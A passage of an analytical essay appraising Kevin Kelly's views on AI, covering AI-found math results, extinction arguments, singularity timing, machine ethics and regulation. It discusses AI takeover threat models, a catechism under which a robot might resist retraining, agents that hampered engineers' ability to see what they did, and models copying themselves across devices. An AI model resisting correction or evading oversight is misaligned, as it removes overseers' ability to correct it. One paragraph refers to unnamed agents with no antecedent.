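Kelly said in 2017 and 2023 that AIs would be strange, alien minds because they run on silicon. His newer theory, that LLMs got their intelligence from human writing, gives a reason to expect them to resemble people. He could answer that a mind may learn from people without resembling them, which seems true of a system that can discuss every science but can't reliably fold a shirt. In that case, training and the lack of a body explain more of the strangeness than silicon does.

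### Proofs and experiments

The largest test of Kelly's claims about what LLMs lack has come from mathematics. The 1939 Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

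In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Andreas Maier (November 2026) described it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. According to the proof, the number of steps in the best possible method grows as n to the power of 2.25 for very large n-by-n matrices. Doubling the width of the matrices therefore multiplies the steps by about 4.8, compared with eight for the method that students learn. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

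These results count against Kelly's view that LLMs lack "disruptive insight". Neither answer was in the training text, because nobody knew it yet. Kelly suggested in July that people use latent space to explore the gaps between known ideas, and he could say that the AI found these answers the same way. But mathematicians make many discoveries that way too, and if it doesn't count as insight, it is hard to say what he thinks is missing. The results do less to undermine his point about continuous learning, since a model can prove a theorem without learning anything from it.

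*Thinkism*, by contrast, is about slow experiments in the world, which mathematical proofs don't need. Mathematicians or a computer can check every step of a proof without waiting for cells to grow. AI's success in mathematics shows how fast it can go when thinking is the main bottleneck. This is compatible with Kelly's claim that thinking is not the main bottleneck in medicine.

Protein folding is a harder case for him. In the 2008 scenario that he mocked, an AI solved it within hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes or hours, where laboratories could take months or years for one. (Kelly credits this to LLMs in *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, but AlphaFold is a specialized system.) AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, so experiments were essential, as he would expect. But Kelly underestimated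 how many new experiments an AI could avoid by learning from past ones.

An AI would have to do something similar for living patients to count strongly against *Thinkism*. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If an AI designed cancer drugs from published data alone, and nearly all of them worked in their first trials, most of the failed rounds that make medicine slow would disappear. Each trial would still take years, so there would be no cure the next day. One such drug could be luck, so the evidence would have to be a long series of them.

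## Extinction, alignment and regulation

Kelly also uses the argument of *Thinkism* against fear of extinction. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That year, Kelly told Warp News, a Swedish site with an optimistic view of technology, that governments should not base AI regulation on this fear. He argued that intelligence alone does not get things done, so a very clever machine would not automatically be powerful. He also argued that billions of people want to survive, and that their will to do so outweighs any will to eliminate them.

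Kelly is right that cleverness is not power. But AI agents can already send messages and run other software, and an AI could persuade or pay people to do what it can't do itself. *Thinkism* is also about discovery, which needs slow experiments, whereas someone can do a lot of damage with existing knowledge. Kelly gives the reason himself in *Protopia* (2026), where he explains why terrible futures are so easy to imagine. There are millions of ways to break a thing and few ways to get it right, and destroying a skyscraper takes far less energy than building one.

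In his argument about will, he treats extinction as a hunt, in which the prey's wish to live counts against the predator's wish to kill. But many species have died out without being hunted. The Xerces blue, a butterfly of the San Francisco dunes, disappeared in the early 1940s after the city built over most of its habitat, though nobody meant to harm it. Other species lose their food or nesting sites to a competitor that takes no notice of them. An AI that took land and electricity for its own projects could likewise endanger people without any will to eliminate them.

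Unlike butterflies, people might see the loss coming, and they can protest, pass laws and switch off machines. So Kelly's argument works fairly well for a slow loss that everyone notices, but less well if the loss is fast or if no company or country wants to be the first to stop.

### The case for alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a danger of this kind in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was called the Singularity Institute when Kelly mocked its two-day scenario in 2008.

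They start from how companies make AI. Engineers don't write down a model's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, so the model is "grown" rather than "crafted", a distinction Soares also discussed on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A model can behave well in training and still end up with drives that nobody intended. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more offspring but produced people who enjoy sweet food and invented sweeteners without calories. They argue that a superintelligence with unintended goals would have little use for people but could use the energy and materials people live on. It would kill its makers before they could learn from the mistake. In the podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025), Soares and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, therefore call for a worldwide halt.

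Kelly says that nobody programmed the intelligence of language models, which fits the first step of this argument. The weakest part is the certainty of the conclusion. Even if training produces unintended goals, it doesn't follow that nearly all of them would be fatal to everyone, and engineers might learn enough from smaller failures to prevent a fatal one. The argument can still matter for policy if its conclusion is uncertain.

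Some people inside the companies hold a less certain version of this view. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training advanced models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned that September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of extinction this decade above ten percent. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems, said that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed. He said they keep building it because they expect a competitor to do so if they stop.

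The ten percent figure is a personal judgment, and Gilman notes that one critic thought Hubinger had made it up. Marks's point about competition is more useful because it answers Kelly directly. Even if every builder wants humanity to survive, competition can still lead them to go ahead.

### Is the singularity always near?

Kelly's argument about timing goes back to *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on The Technium. He first published it between 14 February 2006, the date of a chart file it includes, and 3 May, when Kurzweil answered it. He reissued it in his newsletter around the beginning of February 2026, when Hacker News readers discussed it.

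The argument is about exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage every year. On an ordinary chart, the curve looks flat for a long time and then shoots upwards, but where it seems to do so depends on where the chart ends. If the chart is extended by ten years, the part that looked steep now looks flat, and the curve shoots upwards near the new end. Someone drawing the chart in 1800 would also have thought that takeoff was imminent. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) had already made much the same objection to Kurzweil's book, arguing that exponential curves have no "knee". Kelly concludes that the singularity "is always near" and will never arrive. He repeated the point to Gilman in September 2026.

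Kelly is right that a steep-looking curve is no evidence that a takeoff is imminent, but it isn't evidence that one is distant either. If every year looks like the year before takeoff, the year that actually precedes it will look no different from the rest.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepted that an exponential looks the same at every point but said that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same doubling took it from 10 million to 20 million and changed the world. Kurzweil also found a mistake in one of Kelly's charts, which measured time back from the present on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the step from ten years ago to one year ago is as wide as the step from a million years ago to 100,000, so extending the line to the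 present proves nothing.

Kelly's argument also assumes that growth is no faster than exponential. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, so that the first took 16 years, the next eight, then four and so on, any number of doublings would fit within 32 years. This curve does have a singularity at a fixed date, and it looks different from different points because the doublings keep getting shorter. No real quantity can become infinite, but one could grow enormously before it hit a physical limit. An AI that speeds up AI research might produce growth of this kind. *singularity as phase transition* (2011) reports that information technology had improved faster than exponentially over the long run. Testing Kelly's assumption therefore means measuring whether the doublings are getting shorter.

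The essay's more important argument, according to Kelly, is that people inside a great transition can't perceive it. He calls language a singularity of sorts and imagines a caveman whose friends think he is drunk when he tries to convince them that they are all talking. But language probably developed over many generations, while a person can now watch AI change over a few years. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders already say they are in the turning point. They may be wrong, but Kelly can't be confident of that, because his own theory implies that he wouldn't notice a transition he was living through.

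A reader of the reissued essay objected that a phase transition doesn't need a special point on a curve. Water, for example, cools smoothly but still freezes at a particular temperature. Kelly agreed wholeheartedly. He admitted that he had confused this older idea of a singularity with an intelligence explosion, and said that a phase transition could come any day. He conceded much more in this reply than in the essay.

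### Evidence of a takeoff

In 2006, Kelly also asked whether people are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. A chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but can't make a mind smarter than its own, and people might be in the same position. AI companies are best placed to find out, because they can observe how much their models help build the next ones.

Kelly's own figures show fast but steady progress. In *Most Improbable Agent of You* (2026), he says that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has halved roughly every eight months. This is ordinary exponential growth, and it would point to an explosion only if the halving time were getting shorter.

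The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (2026), thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but he isn't sure they will.

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin asks whether demand for computation will grow fast enough, as prices fall, to repay the companies building data centers. He finds it a bit more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, than that it will take over the economy, though he says nobody can tell for sure. Whether demand will grow fast enough is a question about sales, so answering it won't settle how much AI speeds up its own improvement.

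### Heaven, doom and protopia

Kelly told Gilman that "there is something to 'the rapture of the nerds'", a joke that compares the singularity to Jesus lifting believers into heaven. Kelly finds it silly that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with nothing in between. He had made the comparison in more detail in 2006, when he said that believers in both events expect them soon and hope for repaired bodies and an escape from death. Kelly is religious himself and had a conversion experience in Jerusalem, so he doesn't mean that religion is foolish.

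The comparison with religious forecasts fits Kurzweil's hope of living until the singularity and then forever, but not Hubinger's view so well, since he puts the chance of extinction at a little over ten percent and so thinks it probably won't happen. A forecast that resembles a religious one can also still be correct.

In January 2026, Kelly offered another explanation in *The Unpredicted vs the Over-Expected*, published on The Technium. Science fiction writers hardly anticipated the internet, but they wrote about robots and AI for a century, and in their stories these nearly always brought disaster. He thinks the public learned to fear AI from these stories before it had any experience of the technology. This is plausible for the public, but it explains less about engineers who became alarmed while training the models.

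Kelly's alternative to heaven and doom is protopia, a word he coined in 2011 and explained at length in July 2026. A protopian world improves by perhaps one or two percent a year, so little that people notice only when they look back. Every invention that solves a problem creates new ones, as ships created shipwrecks. People gain a few more choices from each round, such as jobs that didn't exist before. Kelly applies this to AI too, which he calls the most powerful technology people have invented and expects to cause "the greatest problems we have ever had".

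Improvement of one percent a year compounds to about 2.7 times in a century, which is a good reason to value slow progress but doesn't show that it will continue. Kelly admits that the chance of dystopia in our lifetimes is above zero, and a catastrophe could destroy centuries of progress in a year. Protopia also relies on people solving each new problem after it appears, which requires them to survive it long enough to do so.

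### Teaching machines ethics

Kelly has said a lot about which values machines should have but very little about how engineers could check that a machine has them. In *Techno-Optimism, Risk vs. Regulation, and China*, an undated Singularity Radio interview that probably predates ChatGPT, he called teaching ethics to AI "actually pretty easy". He said, much as he had in 2014, that the difficulty is that human ethics are inconsistent.

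Kelly developed this in *Robots Will Make Us Better Humans* (2022), on The Technium. He returns to the driverless car, whose makers must decide in advance whom to protect in a crash. He hopes such choices will give machines better ethics than ours, which people will then try to match. But he adds that engineers generally teach the cars to favor the passengers, because buyers want that. In his own example, buyers' preferences decide whom the car protects, so it shows little moral progress.

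His most detailed attempt is *A Catechism for Robots* (2026), an April draft in which a robot asks questions and gets answers. Kelly says the robot should be honest and humble, obey the law, and check whether its values have drifted. It should heed people "to the extent they are doing good" and challenge them if they intend harm, including harm to the robot itself. It should protect itself unless that conflicts with helping people or avoiding harm, a rule close to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. If someone orders it to do harm, Kelly says there are no rules, and the robot must weigh how sure it is, how bad the harm would be and how much people trust it.

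The answers are humane, and the emphasis on humility is sensible. But Kelly never tells the robot to let people correct, retrain or stop it. A robot with slightly wrong values might see retraining as harm and resist it, and the catechism would seem to support that resistance. Telling the robot to trust its training doesn't help if the training went wrong, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

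### Can people still reprogram an AI?

In a 2014 reply to Lanier on The Technium, Kelly argued that people would reprogram any AI they weren't satisfied with, and said he knew of no AI decision that its creators had regretted. There has since been such a case. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users soon got it to post racist messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologized.

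These agents didn't rewrite themselves or lock anyone out. OpenAI found out what they had done and could still change them, which supports Kelly. But engineers can correct only the behavior they know about, and the agents had interfered with engineers' ability to find out. Kelly asked in 2014 what an AI would gain by shutting people out. It now appears that an AI can weaken human control without any wish for independence, just by pursuing a task too persistently.

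Reprogramming is also easiest when one company runs the AI on its own computers. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, quotes a warning from Anthropic that small models may be months away from copying themselves between household devices such as smart ovens. Nobody could shut down such a model from one place, and the same problem would apply to Kelly's preferred future, a swarm of countless small AIs.

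### Which rules he would accept

Kelly told Singularity Radio that regulation is necessary and "part of civilization", but that it must not come too early. He rejects the precautionary principle, which he describes as banning a technology until someone proves it harmless. He says nobody can prove that, and that the older technologies people use instead also cause harm. He prefers what he calls the proactionary principle, which means trying a technology, continuing to check what it does, and moving it to uses where it helps more and harms less. For example, he would compare an AI's bias with that of the system it replaced.

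This is a reasonable way to handle bias or car accidents, where people can learn from early failures. It offers little protection against irreversible failures, the most extreme of which is extinction. Kelly would reply that nobody can write good rules against an imaginary harm. That is partly true, but governments require reactor designers to plan for meltdowns before any reactor of that design has melted down.

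In January 2026 Kelly still objected to attempts to regulate AI "before it is even operational". That description was already out of date, because hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. Their use has also produced plenty of evidence, which by his own standard could justify some rules. He hasn't said which rules he would accept or named an AI safety law he supports. He has also written little about the subject lately. RSS Parrot lists twelve posts on his blog from late June to mid-October 2026, and none is presented as being about extinction or regulation.

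### The claims about danger in 2026

| Earlier claim | Status by 2026 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| People can correct an AI that behaves badly, and have decades to do so (2014) | Softened | He still relies on correction, but agrees that an abrupt transition could come any day |
| An AI that reprograms itself to lock people out is the least likely scenario (2014) | Dropped without comment | He imagines robots that protect themselves and create successors (*A Catechism for Robots*) |
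| Teaching ethics to AIs will improve human ethics (2014) | Kept | He repeats it almost unchanged (*Robots Will Make Us Better Humans*) |
| Superhuman AI is a remote threat and no guide for policy (2017) | Kept | Dystopia has a chance above zero, and rules made from fear are premature (*Protopia*; *The Unpredicted vs the Over-Expected*) |

"Dropped" is the least certain of these verdicts because it rests on Kelly's silence and on a draft written for robots, so he may still believe the claim. He has conceded a little on the last row. In *New Units of Knowledge* (2026), he allows that AI may not be a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's term for their view that AI will spread gradually and stay under human control, as electricity did.

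The "decades" in the first row fit badly with Kelly's recent estimates. He based that timescale in 2014 on the claim that AI was not improving exponentially. He now expects individuals to be able to train a model like today's best within about a decade. The company that made one of today's models can correct a dangerous flaw in it, but by Kelly's estimate a great many people could have built their own by then.
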